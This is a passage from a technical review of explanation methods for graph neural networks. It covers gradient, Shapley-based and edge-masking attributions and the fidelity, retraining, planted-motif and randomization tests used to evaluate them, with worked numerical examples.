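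Researchers can also merge each feature's scores across nodes. *Interpretability of Graph Neural Networks to Assess Effects of Global Change Drivers* (2025), a study of ecological networks, defines a score for each feature at each node and an overall score for each feature. Positive and negative scores can cancel here too, if a feature raises the output at some nodes and lowers it at others.

### Scores that change when the atom does not

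Chemists often compare two molecules that share a core and differ in one fragment. *MolLedger* (Ji, 2026) used such pairs to test integrated gradients and several other methods on models of how drugs behave in the body. For nearly every property, the methods attributed a substantial part of the change in the prediction to the shared core, whereas chemists would intuitively attribute the change to the fragment. The main exception was logD, a measure of how readily a compound dissolves in fat compared with water.

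Ji attributes this to interactions between fragments and suggests that it may be unavoidable in an accurate model. For example, suppose a model's output is the product of the core's value and the fragment's value. If the core stays at 1 and the fragment changes from 1 to 3, the output rises from 1 to 3. With a zero reference, the Shapley value splits each output equally between the two, so the core's score rises from 0.5 to 1.5 although the core is the same in both molecules.

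## Attributing an output to edges and graph structure

Many edges have no features. Such an edge only determines which nodes exchange messages, so the network has no input value for a backward pass to score. Baldassarre and Azizpour point out that neither gradients nor relevance scores reach these edges, even though their presence can decide the output. DeepLIFT has the same limitation. Edges in the infection task could be scored only because each had a feature marking it as virtual or not.

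### A weight on every edge

One remedy is to multiply each message by a weight that equals 1. This leaves the output unchanged, but the weight is now a number that any attribution method can score. If a node adds up three neighbours with values of 5, 4 and 0, its output becomes

y = 5w₁ + 4w₂ + 0w₃,

and the gradient with respect to the weights is (5, 4, 0). Deleting an edge lowers this output by exactly the edge's score. Edge weights also help when every feature equals its reference and so scores 0. If all three neighbours have a value of 1, each edge weight still has a gradient of 1.

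An edge, unlike an atom, has a natural reference, because a weight of 0 means the edge is absent. Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT can use this reference. When a node has two sick neighbours and its output is saturated, both methods assign ½ to each edge, while the gradient is 0.

The weakness of this approach is that real edges are either there or not. The derivative at w = 1 describes a slightly weaker edge, which never occurs in the data. Suppose the output depends on one edge through two ReLUs:

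y = ReLU(w) − 2·ReLU(w − 0.5).

The output is 0 with or without the edge, but the derivative at w = 1 is −1, which suggests that deleting the edge would raise the output by 1. Integrated gradients correctly gives the edge a score of 0, because a single edge's score must equal the total change in output. With several edges, how integrated gradients divides the total among them depends on how the network responds to edge weights between 0 and 1.

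GNNExplainer and PGExplainer, two widely used explanation methods for graph networks, learn fractional edge weights that keep the prediction roughly the same. Duval and Malliaros (2021), in *GraphSVX*, warn that such weights can add meanings the original graph did not have. Schlichtkrull, De Cao and Titov (2020), in *Interpreting Graph Neural Networks for NLP with Differentiable Edge Masking*, train a small network, GraphMask, to switch each edge on or off in each layer. A switch has no useful derivative, so during training they use a random variable that can be exactly 0 but can also take values between 0 and 1.

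One test used a network that compares how many edges of two colours a graph has, so a correct explanation highlights every edge of both colours. Integrated gradients found 93.5% of these edges, and GraphMask found all of them. A search for the smallest set of edges that preserves the prediction found only 16.7%, because one edge of the more common colour is enough to produce the same answer. A set of edges can therefore preserve the prediction while leaving out edges the network used.

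### When one deletion changes the other edges

Many graph networks divide each message by a number that depends on how many neighbours a node has. If a node averages three neighbours with values of 5, 4 and 0, its output is 3. A program can remove one neighbour's message by leaving it out of the sum and still dividing by 3, or by deleting the edge and dividing by 2.

| Neighbour's value | Fall in output, dividing by 3 | Fall in output, dividing by 2 |
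|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.67 | 1 |
| 4 | 1.33 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 0 | −1.5 |

The neighbour with a value of 0 pulls the average down, but only the last column shows this. The gradient also depends on the choice of divisor. If the divisor stays at 3, the gradient matches the middle column. If it is the sum of the edge weights, the gradient is (0.67, 0.33, −1), which has the same signs as the last column but smaller magnitudes.

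Graph convolutional networks (GCNs), a common type of graph neural network, divide each message between nodes i and j by √(dᵢdⱼ), where d is a node's number of neighbours plus one. In a path a–b–c, the edge a–b has a weight of 1/√(2 × 3), or about 0.41. Deleting b–c raises that weight to 1/√(2 × 2) = 0.5. Deleting b–c therefore both removes c's message to b and strengthens the connection between a and b.

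Schlichtkrull, De Cao and Titov observe that a network may need some edges only for this normalization. GraphMask therefore replaces an unneeded message with a learned constant instead of deleting the edge, so the number of neighbours stays the same.

### Following the signal through each round

As another remedy, Baldassarre and Azizpour suggest collecting relevance after every round of message passing. If the relevance is at node A before a round and at node B after it, it must have passed along the edge between them. This identifies the edge without giving it a feature or a weight.

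One edge can carry messages in several layers. Suppose nodes a and b start at 0 and 1, and each adds the other's value to its own in both of two layers. After the first layer both are 1, and after the second a is 2. The edge from b to a scores 1 in each layer if the layers have separate weights for it, and 2 if they share one weight. Deleting the edge from both layers also lowers a's output by 2.

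Averaging an edge's scores over the layers can be misleading, because an early message must still pass through the later layers. Shin, Li and colleagues (2024) show this in *Faithful and Accurate Self-Attention Attribution for Message Passing Neural Networks* for networks that use attention to weight each edge. In their example, an edge into the target node has a weight of 0.9 in the first layer and 0.25 in the second, so its average is 0.575. But the second layer multiplies what the target node received in the first layer by only 0.25. They therefore score the edge 0.25 + 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.475. Their method uses only the attention weights, not the messages' content, so an edge can score highly even if its message is all zeros.

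### One path, two answers

Shapley values avoid fractional edges because they only compare runs of the network in which each player is either present or absent. On a graph, the players can be nodes, edges or whole subgraphs. The scores depend heavily on how the method handles absent players.

In this example, the graph is the path a–b–c and the network has two layers. In each layer, a node's new value is the sum of its neighbours' values, and the output is the final value of a. Node a starts at 0 and c starts at 1. The first layer moves c's value to b, and the second moves it to a, so the output is 1. The starting value of b cannot reach a in exactly two steps. In the table, b and c are the players, and a is always kept.

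| Absent nodes | Neither b nor c | Only b | Only c | Both | Score of b | Score of c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Features set to zero | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

When absent nodes are removed from the graph, c can't affect a without b, so b and c share the credit. When absent nodes stay in the graph with their features set to zero, b still passes on c's message, so c gets all the credit. Both rows are exact Shapley values for the same prediction, but the first measures which nodes the output depends on, and the second measures which nodes the information came from.

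Deletion gives more credit to nodes that connect others. If b had ten neighbours like c, the output would be 10. Deletion would give b a score of 5 and each of the ten 0.5, while setting features to zero would give b 0 and each of the ten 1. Deleting edges splits credit in the same way as deleting nodes. In the original path, a–b and b–c each score 0.5, because c's signal reaches a only when both edges are present.

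Both approaches can produce unrealistic inputs. Baldassarre and Azizpour note that changing one atom or bond can turn a molecule into a different one or make it chemically invalid. Setting an atom's features to zero keeps its bonds but leaves a node that doesn't represent an atom.

### Sampling nodes and edges

Duval and Malliaros's method, GraphSVX, explains a prediction for one node. The players are the other nodes and the target node's own features. It works in four steps:

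1. Discard nodes too far away for their messages to reach the target, and features of the target that are close to their average.
2. Sample coalitions, starting with the smallest and largest.
3. Run the network on each coalition, replacing absent features with their averages and disconnecting absent nodes.
4. Fit a weighted linear regression, as Kernel SHAP does, and use its coefficients as the scores.

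To save time, GraphSVX varies the features only when no other nodes are present, and varies the nodes only when all the features are present. With ten of each, this reduces the number of coalitions from about a million to about two thousand. But it also changes how the method divides credit between features and nodes. Suppose the output is the target's feature multiplied by its neighbour's value, both equal to 1, and the feature's average is 0. The ordinary Shapley value gives each ½. GraphSVX never removes the feature while the neighbour is present, so the neighbour gets 1 and the feature 0.

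GraphSVX also makes an exception to step 3. If a node in the coalition has lost its connection to the target, GraphSVX restores a shortest path between them and gives the nodes along it neutral features. In the path a–b–c, it therefore restores b for the coalition containing only c, and the output is 1. As a result, c gets all the credit, as it would if GraphSVX only set absent nodes' features to zero instead of disconnecting them. Duval and Malliaros add the exception because distant nodes would otherwise get too little credit.

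*GNNShap* (Akkas, 2024) treats edges as players and removes those absent from a coalition. It first discards edges whose messages can't reach the target node within the network's layers. On the Cora citation network, this removes 78 edges per prediction on average. It then samples coalitions of every size, runs them in large batches on a graphics processor, and fits the same kind of regression. If a coalition contains no edge into the target node, no message can reach the target, so the program reuses the output for the empty coalition, which avoids about a fifth of the runs.

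For 100 nodes in Cora, GNNShap took 6.7 seconds with 10,000 samples per node, while GraphSVX took 908 seconds with 1,000. Most of the difference comes from faster software, since GraphSVX's way of choosing coalitions took only 24 seconds when run in Akkas's program. Each prediction involved 159 edges on average, which allows about 10⁴⁸ possible coalitions, so even 10,000 samples cover almost none of them. Akkas acknowledges that the method does not guarantee accuracy.

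### Treating a subgraph as one player

Adding up the scores of single nodes doesn't always give the score of the group. Suppose the output is 1 if three nodes are all present and 0 otherwise. Each node's Shapley value is ⅓, so two of them add up to ⅔. But if those two count as one player, there are only two players, and the pair gets ½.

In *On Explainability of Graph Neural Networks via Subgraph Explorations*, Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2021) score groups of nodes directly with SubgraphX. It starts with the whole graph and removes one node at a time, keeping the largest connected piece. At each step, it estimates the Shapley value of the remaining subgraph, treating the subgraph as one player and the nodes around it as the others. A tree search repeats this 20 times, favouring removals that led to high scores before, and returns the highest-scoring subgraph within a size limit. To leave a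 node out when scoring, SubgraphX sets its features to zero but keeps its edges, because Yuan and colleagues consider graph networks very sensitive to changes in structure.

SubgraphX scores a subgraph using only the nodes close enough to exchange messages with it, and samples 100 coalitions for each score. On molecules with an average of 25 atoms, it took 78 seconds per molecule, compared with 16 for GNNExplainer. Without sampling, it took more than ten hours. Yuan and colleagues also report that SubgraphX is 11 times faster than a version that uses all nodes, but that version used 1,000 samples instead of 100. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much time the restriction to nearby nodes saves.

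Larger neighbourhoods make the search much slower. Akkas left SubgraphX out of the comparison because explaining 15 nodes in Cora took more than 6,000 seconds, even though each had fewer than 50 relevant edges.

### Coalitions that have to be connected

Some researchers object to running a graph network on disconnected pieces. They use a variant of the Shapley value that Roger Myerson introduced in 1977 for players who can cooperate only through a network. In this variant, the value of a disconnected coalition is the sum of the values of its connected pieces. According to the review *Game-theoretic Network Centrality* (2018), this is because players in different pieces cannot communicate.

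*GStarX* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the objection with a sentence containing "good-natured" and "not a bad way". In the sentence's graph, "bad" connects "good" and "not". An ordinary Shapley calculation also tests "not" and "good" without "bad", and this misleading combination can lower the score of "good". The following invented outputs show the effect.

| Words present | Model's output | Value under Myerson's rule |
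|---|---|---|
| good | 1 | 1 |
| bad | −1 | −1 |
| not | 0 | 0 |
| good, bad | 0 | 0 |
| bad, not | 1 | 1 |
| good, not | −1 | 1 |
| all three | 2 | 2 |

The ordinary Shapley value gives each word ⅔. The Myerson value gives 1 to "good", 1 to "not" and 0 to "bad". The two calculations differ only in the value they use for the coalition of "good" and "not". The Shapley calculation uses the model's output of −1, and the Myerson calculation uses the sum of 1 and 0.

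*Explaining Graph Neural Networks via Structure-aware Interaction Index* (Bui, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) extends the Myerson value to pairs of nodes. In this example, the index assigns 1 to "good", −1 to "bad", 0 to "not" and 2 to the pair "not" and "bad", which describes the sentence well. The paper's program, MAGE, estimates the pair scores by sampling, then searches for several connected groups of nodes with large positive or negative totals.

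MAGE runs the network only on connected subgraphs, which can save a lot of computation when the graph has few edges. A chain of 30 nodes has about a billion coalitions but only 465 connected ones. *GISExplainer* (Xian, Liu and colleagues, 2024) also keeps the explanation connected. It adds one edge at a time, choosing each by its positive and negative interactions with the others.

If a network's readout adds up the nodes, the Myerson value equals the ordinary Shapley value with deleted nodes. Messages never pass between disconnected pieces, so the output for two pieces is already the sum of their separate outputs, and Myerson's rule makes no difference. *L-Shapley and C-Shapley* (2018) proposes a similar score based on connected coalitions and finds that it equals the Myerson value when the effects of disconnected groups add up.

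The two values differ when a later layer combines the pieces in a nonlinear way, as the sentence model must do to return −1 for "good" and "not". The Myerson value does not reflect that output. Bui and colleagues argue that disconnected graphs are unlike the training data, so the network's outputs for them may be misleading. The Myerson value is therefore a sensible choice for someone who considers the −1 an artefact, but not for someone who wants to know whether the model combines distant words.

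Zhang and colleagues use the Hamiache–Navarro value, which also depends on how the nodes are connected. For a coalition S and a neighbouring node j, the surplus from cooperation is v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) − v({j}). The method adds a fraction of this surplus to the value of S, does the same for every connected coalition, and repeats until the values stop changing. The final value of a single node is its score.

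If a also counts as a player in the path a–b–c, and absent nodes are deleted, the output is 1 only when all three nodes are present, so the Shapley and Myerson values both give each node ⅓. The Hamiache–Navarro value gives b ½ and the other two ¼ each, because b is next to both.

The Shapley value averages outputs from a network that uses the graph's structure, so Zhang and colleagues' criticism that it ignores this structure applies only to its weights. Deletion already gave b half the credit in the two-player version of the path. The Hamiache–Navarro value adds a second preference for central nodes, which comes from the scoring rule rather than the model.

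### Exact values from short-range messages

*Exact Computation of Any-Order Shapley Interactions for Graph Neural Networks* (Muschalik, Fumagalli and colleagues, 2025) shows how to use the limited reach of messages to compute Shapley values without sampling. If the readout and the output layer are both linear, the output is a sum of one term per node, and each term depends only on the neighbourhood whose messages reach that node. Nodes that never appear together in one of these neighbourhoods therefore can't interact.

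Their program, GraphSHAP-IQ, lists every subset of every neighbourhood and runs the network once for each. It then calculates the joint effect of each set S that none of its smaller subsets explains,

m(S) = Σ_{T⊆S} (−1)^{|S|−|T|} v(T),

and divides it equally among the members of S. A node's total is its Shapley value. In the path a–b–c with deleted nodes, the only nonzero joint effect belongs to b and c together, and 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1 gives each of them ½.

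For a chain of 30 nodes and a network with one layer, this takes 116 runs instead of about a billion. For one real molecule with 30 atoms, it took 7,693 runs. The number of runs grows roughly in proportion to the size of the graph but exponentially with the size of the neighbourhoods, so dense graphs and deep networks can still require too many runs to be practical. For those, the program can ignore interactions above a chosen size and return approximate scores.

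The joint effects can also be informative by themselves. In a molecule that the network correctly classified as containing a benzene ring, the ring's six carbon atoms together had the largest positive effect. In another that it classified as likely to cause mutations, the interactions within the groups of one nitrogen and two oxygen atoms mattered more than the nitrogen atoms alone.

The method requires a linear readout. When Muschalik and colleagues trained a network with a nonlinear readout, they found interactions between atoms too far apart to exchange messages. They warn that other Shapley methods for graphs often assume such interactions are negligible. SubgraphX, for example, leaves out distant nodes even though it explains a probability, which is a nonlinear function of the logits.

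### What each method counts as absent

The last column of the table shows whether b gets credit for passing on c's signal in the path a–b–c.

| Method | Players | Treatment of absent players | Credit for b |
|---|---|---|---|
| GraphSVX | Nodes and the target's features | Disconnects nodes, but restores paths that others need | No |
| SubgraphX | A subgraph and the nodes around it | Sets features to zero and keeps edges | No |
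| GNNShap | Edges | Removes edges | Yes, through the edge a–b |
| GStarX | Nodes | Deletes nodes | Yes |
| MAGE | Nodes | Deletes nodes and adds up separate pieces | Yes |
| GraphSHAP-IQ | Nodes | Replaces features with the graph's average and keeps edges | No |

Muschalik and colleagues keep the edges because a network trained on whole molecules often performs poorly on isolated fragments. They acknowledge that deleting nodes or edges could reveal other properties of the network. Their program can also use other replacements, as long as an absent node affects only the nodes its messages can reach.

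Like any mean reference, the average gives no credit to features that equal it, which is a problem when the nodes are alike. Benzene drawn without its hydrogens, for example, is a ring of six carbon atoms. If the element is the only feature, every Shapley value is 0, even if the network has detected the ring.

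## Testing attributions on graphs

A node's Shapley value depends on whether an absent node is deleted from the graph or kept with blank features. Removal tests require the same choice, because they also leave out part of the graph. Randomization tests and tests against a known answer also work differently on graphs, since even an untrained network sends messages only along the input graph's edges.

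### Two fidelity scores

Most removal tests on graphs start from a set S of high-scoring edges or nodes. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey of Explainable Graph Neural Networks*, give the two usual measures. If G is the whole graph and p is the probability of the class, they are

Fidelity⁺ = p(G) − p(G without S)

Fidelity⁻ = p(G) − p(S alone),

each averaged over many graphs. A good explanation has a high Fidelity⁺, because the prediction needs the chosen edges, and a low Fidelity⁻, because those edges are enough to produce it. These are comprehensiveness and sufficiency under other names. Choosing every edge makes Fidelity⁻ zero automatically, so a fair comparison uses sets of the same size.

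GraphFramEx, an evaluation framework that Amara, Ying and colleagues introduced in 2022, combines the two in a characterization score, the harmonic mean of Fidelity⁺ and 1 − Fidelity⁻:

2 · Fidelity⁺ · (1 − Fidelity⁻) / (Fidelity⁺ + 1 − Fidelity⁻).

In the earlier example, the network outputs 1 if a person has at least one sick neighbour, and the person has two. An explanation with only one of the two edges has a perfect Fidelity⁻ of 0, because that edge alone preserves the prediction. But its Fidelity⁺ is also 0, because the other edge still produces the same prediction when the first is removed. The characterization score is therefore 0, whereas an ordinary average would be ½. An explanation with both edges scores 1.

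Fidelity⁺ and Fidelity⁻ are easy to confuse. *Quantifying Explanation Quality in Graph Neural Networks using Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) uses a weighted version of the characterization score but swaps their formulas. Taken literally, the swapped formulas would give the explanation with both edges the lowest possible score.

Fidelity⁻ can also be negative. If the model predicts a class with probability 0.6 from the whole graph and 0.95 from the chosen edges alone, Fidelity⁻ is −0.35, which counts as better than the 0 for preserving the probability exactly. Wang and colleagues point out that GNNExplainer's objective pushes the probability up whatever its original value, so this can easily happen. Taking the absolute difference avoids the problem.

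*Explainability in Graph Neural Networks: A Taxonomic Survey* (2020) compared the fidelity of several methods with that of random edge scores. Most methods did better than random, which the survey takes as a sign that the fidelity scores are correct. This is weak evidence, because a flawed measure can also score a method above random. DeepLIFT's results were unstable across data sets. The survey suggests this is because DeepLIFT does not use graph information, but the comparison does not test that explanation.

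### Predicting the effect of deleted edges

Fidelity tests only the chosen set, whereas Wang and colleagues tested the scores themselves. They measured infidelity, the squared error when the scores are used to predict how random changes to the edges affect the network's output. On Cora, they compared the plain gradient with integrated gradients, which used a graph without edges as its reference.

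| Random change to the edges | Error of the gradient | Error of integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Change each weight by up to 0.5 | 0.0007 | 0.21 |
| Delete each edge with probability ½ | 0.38 | 0.74 |

The gradient predicts the effect of changing an edge's weight very well, but the effect of deleting an edge much less well. Wang and colleagues prove that a graph network with more than one graph layer is generally not linear in its edges, even over a small region, because the weights of successive edges multiply.

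If the two edges of the path a–b–c from the previous section have weights w₁ and w₂, the output is w₁w₂. At (1, 1), the gradient is (1, 1) and integrated gradients gives (½, ½).

| Change | Actual fall in output | Predicted by the gradient | Predicted by integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower both weights by 0.1 | 0.19 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Delete one edge | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Delete both edges | 1 | 2 | 1 |

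Neither list of scores predicts all three changes, and no other list could, because deleting one edge has the same effect as deleting both.

### Graphs unlike any in training

Unrealistic inputs are a more serious problem for removal tests on graphs than on images. A tester can make a grey patch on a photograph smaller or fainter, but cannot partly delete a bond, and deleting even one bond can leave an invalid molecule. Schlichtkrull and colleagues add that a network may become unstable if every node had many neighbours in training but some have only a few in the test.

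Amara, El-Assady and Ying (2023) show this in *GInX-Eval* with molecules that a network had classified as toxic. When they kept only the high-scoring parts, the network's internal representations of these fragments were closer to those of non-toxic molecules, and it classified them as non-toxic, even though they were valid toxic fragments. A fidelity score would count this error against the explanation, although the error arose because the network had not been trained on such small fragments.

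They then scored explanations whose quality they already knew, using a measure that rewards preserving the prediction. On graphs made from handwritten digits, a deliberately wrong explanation that reversed the importance of every edge scored best. On BA-2Motifs, where each graph contains either a five-node ring or a house-shaped group of nodes, random scores did best. On all but one of the data sets with known answers, the supposedly correct explanations scored only about 0.5 out of 1.

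*Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* (2023) found that removing parts of a correct explanation can raise its Fidelity⁺, when it should lower it. On BA-2Motifs, Fidelity⁺ was highest when the explanation was missing half of the true edges. The paper's modified version of the score fell steadily as the explanations got worse.

Which methods perform best also depends on how the program removes an edge. Amara and colleagues compared deleting edges, which can also remove nodes, with setting edge weights to zero, which keeps every node. The three best methods differed between the two approaches on five of the six data sets.

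### Retraining on reduced graphs

Retraining makes the reduced graphs familiar to the network, as it does for images with missing pixels. GInX-Eval uses a cheaper version, which continues training the original network instead of starting again:

1. Rank the edges of every training and test graph by their scores.
2. Remove the top tenth from all the graphs.
3. Continue training the network on the reduced training graphs.
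4. Record the share of reduced test graphs that it now gets wrong.
5. Repeat with the top two tenths, and so on.

A larger share of errors means that the removed edges were more informative. A second measure, EdgeRank, gives more weight to errors that appear early. A 0.4 rise in the error rate counts in full if it happens over the first 10% of edges removed, but as only 0.08 if it happens between 80% and 90%.

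The ranking of methods changed considerably with further training. In the plain test that set edge weights to zero, Grad-CAM and Occlusion, which measures the effect of removing parts of the input, scored highest on four of the six data sets. With further training, GNNExplainer and PGMExplainer, which fits a probabilistic model to the network's behaviour, ranked above Occlusion and the gradient-based methods. The gradient-based methods, including integrated gradients, were often no better than random.

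Besides further training, the change may also be due to which edges each test removed. The plain test kept the high-scoring edges and removed the rest, while GInX-Eval removed the high-scoring ones. An explanation can be sufficient without being necessary, as with the two sick neighbours, so the two tests could rank methods differently even if every reduced graph were realistic.

In *On Discprecncies between Perturbation Evaluations of Graph Neural Network Attributions*, Rezaei, Dizaji and colleagues (2024) trained one network from scratch on only the highest-scoring edges and another on only the lowest-scoring ones, then tested both on complete graphs. High accuracy after training on a few top edges shows that those edges are predictive, while high accuracy after training on the bottom edges shows that the attribution method missed some predictive ones. They argue that low accuracy proves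 little, because training can fail for other reasons.

Both tests are necessary because one motif can be enough to separate two classes. On BA-2Motifs, a network trained on Grad-CAM's top edges was accurate, but so was one trained on its bottom edges, because Grad-CAM had highlighted only one of the two motifs.

Rezaei and colleagues compared Grad-CAM, GNNExplainer, PGExplainer and SubgraphX on five data sets. GNNExplainer was close to random in most settings, which conflicts with its high rank in GInX-Eval. PGExplainer identified both motifs precisely on BA-2Motifs, but was close to random after they added a third class with a triangle. It also missed one of the motifs on a different type of network. They conclude that retraining can compare methods for a particular network, data set and number of edges, but cannot rank them in general.

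Another complication in retraining on molecules is that an atom keeps its features after losing all its bonds. On two biological data sets, networks trained with almost no edges still reached accuracies of 65% and 85%. Removing the isolated atoms too lowered these to 17% and 65%, so the atoms accounted for much of the accuracy that had seemed to come from the few remaining edges.

As on images, retraining measures what a new network can learn, not what the original network used. Rezaei and colleagues trained two types of network on the same Grad-CAM explanations, which had come from only one of the two types. The networks' accuracies differed substantially, so the result depends on the new network as well as on the explanation.

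### Planted answers

Synthetic graphs let a tester decide in advance which edges determine the label. In BA-Shapes, 80 house-shaped groups of nodes are attached to a large random graph, and the network has to identify a node's position in a house. The edges of the house count as the correct explanation. Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer introduced another benchmark, Infection, in *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong* (2021). A few nodes of a random graph are infected, and the correct explanation is the path from an infected node to the target node.

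Shin and colleagues tested several methods on both benchmarks, using two attention-based networks, GAT and its successor GATv2. The table shows the chance that an edge in the planted explanation scores higher than one outside it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Method | BA-Shapes, GAT | BA-Shapes, GATv2 | Infection, GAT | Infection, GATv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.956 | 0.963 | 0.824 | 0.771 |
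| Guided backpropagation | 0.623 | 0.526 | 0.895 | 0.725 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.623 | 0.523 | 0.947 | 0.785 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.892 | 0.932 | 0.927 | 0.761 |

Guided backpropagation did little better than chance on BA-Shapes but much better on Infection. Integrated gradients, which doesn't discard negative signals, shows the same pattern, so discarding them probably isn't the main cause of guided backpropagation's poor result on BA-Shapes.

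How a program prepares the scores can also change such results. Wang and colleagues examined the common practice of passing the absolute value of each gradient through a sigmoid to turn it into a number between 0 and 1. In theory this preserves the order of the edges. But some gradients were as small as 10⁻⁸, and the sigmoid of such a number is too close to 0.5 to be told apart from it in 32-bit precision, so edges with different gradients can end up tied. By varying the sigmoid's scale and a cut-off for small gradients, they could move the gradient method's result on BA-Shapes anywhere between 0.5 and 1.

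Even in a carefully prepared benchmark, a network may not use the planted motif. Rezaei and colleagues argue that it may reach the same accuracy with a different combination of features. On BA-2Motifs, for example, a network could detect only the ring and classify every other graph as containing a house. A faithful explanation for a graph with a house then need not highlight the house, but the benchmark would count this as an error.

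This objection is weaker for the task in which Schlichtkrull and colleagues had a network compare how many edges there were of each of two colours. The network classified every example correctly, which it could hardly have done without counting both colours. The table shows each method's precision (the share of selected edges that were correct) and recall (the share of correct edges that were selected).

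| Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 88.3% | 93.5% |
| GNNExplainer | 100% | 16.8% |
| GraphMask | 98.8% | 100% |

GNNExplainer, like the search for the smallest set of edges, kept only enough edges to preserve each prediction. GraphMask avoids this by learning one rule for many graphs and deciding whether to keep each edge without access to the final prediction. The size of integrated gradients' scores varied with the number of edges, so no single cut-off separated the useful edges from the others in every graph.

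Schlichtkrull and colleagues tested a real question-answering network, where the correct attributions are unknown, by comparing the scores of whole layers with the effect of removing them. Dropping all messages in the bottom layer lowered accuracy by 26%, against 7% for the top layer. Yet integrated gradients gave the bottom layer 11.3% of its total score, and GNNExplainer gave it 4.3%. Removing a whole layer is a drastic change, so part of the 26% may come from disrupting the layers above, but the scores clearly do not predict which layer's removal lowers accuracy most.

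Matuszek and colleagues address the objection about planted motifs more directly by setting their networks' weights by hand, so the rule is in the networks themselves and not only in the data.

### Trained and untrained networks

The randomization test for graphs follows the one for images. Li, Zhou and colleagues define its result as the average absolute correlation between the scores from a trained network and those from an untrained one with random weights, where a lower correlation is better.

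But the graph itself makes the scores similar, so zero correlation is not a realistic target. Suppose a node adds up neighbours with values of 5, 4 and 0 and multiplies the total by a weight w. The gradients with respect to the edge weights are 5w, 4w and 0. Whatever random number replaces w, the absolute scores keep the same order, and their correlation stays at 1. A node with many neighbours also receives more messages in any network that sums them, and nodes too far away to send a message score zero in every network. Binder and colleagues made a similar argument about image networks, where some patterns of activity persist after partial randomization.

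A better test is to compare the scores from different random networks with one another. Lucatelli, Unterhuber and colleagues did this in *GNN-VIEW* (2026) for a weather-forecasting network that passes messages over a mesh covering the globe. They replaced all its weights with random ones, using five seeds, and explained 50 randomly chosen predictions and the 50 with the largest errors. They used ordinary correlation because the many near-zero scores outside the network's reach would have inflated rank correlation.

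For both integrated gradients and gradient times input, the trained network's scores differed more from the random networks' scores than the random networks' scores differed from one another. This is good evidence that both methods depend on what this network learned.

Lucatelli and colleagues also ran a removal test, replacing inputs with their training averages in order of attribution score. They never removed the latest value of the predicted variable at the target location, because a skip connection copies it straight to the output and any ranking that put it first would have looked faithful. The prediction changed more than when they removed inputs at random or started with the variables that had the largest values. Integrated gradients had an advantage in this test because its reference was also an average state of the weather.

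Wang and colleagues compared explanations at successive stages of training instead of randomizing the weights. On BA-Shapes, the gradient and integrated gradients found the edges of the planted motif more reliably as the network became more accurate. PGExplainer and a version of GNNExplainer with fractional edge weights found them even when the network had barely begun to learn. Those two methods can therefore do well without showing that the network uses the motif, which is a serious weakness of the benchmark as a test of faithfulness.

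Sanchez-Lengeling and colleagues had used a related test in *Evaluating Attribution for Graph Neural Networks* (2020). According to Wang and colleagues, the test involved making networks worse by adding noise to their training data or shuffling the labels. Explanation quality followed the networks' performance more closely for integrated gradients and Grad-CAM than for the other methods.

None of these three studies settles how guided backpropagation, DeepLIFT or SHAP respond when a graph network's weights are random. The failure of guided backpropagation on images may not carry over to graphs, because Nie and colleagues' explanation of it requires many more filters than there are values in an image patch. A node in Cora has 1,433 features, so a graph layer would need an impractically large number of units to reproduce them.

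### One attribution method on eight networks

In *On the Safety of Graph Representation Learning* (May 2026), Guo, Wang and colleagues compared eight graph models on eight data sets. They explained every model with the same attribution method, the gradient with respect to each edge. For each node, they masked the top 10% of edges within two steps and calculated GraphFramEx's characterization score. They then subtracted the score for the same number of random edges and multiplied the difference by 100.

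GFT had the highest average, 31.3, followed by GraphSAGE with 27.2 and GIT with 24.3. The other five models averaged 14 or less. Guo and colleagues conclude that only a few models consistently give edge scores better than random ones, though their figures show a difference in degree more than a sharp division. Even on its weakest data set, GraphMAE had a small positive difference of 1.2. For GCN on the Citeseer citation network, the difference was 5.4, but its standard deviation over five runs was 5.7, so GCN was not reliably better than random there.

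The benchmark shows that one attribution method can score well on one network and poorly on another. It does not compare attribution methods, and a low result doesn't necessarily mean the gradient was wrong. If a network classifies each node almost entirely from that node's own features, masking edges changes almost nothing, so Fidelity⁺ is close to 0 for every set of edges. The difference from random is then also close to 0, even if the gradient correctly scores every edge near zero.
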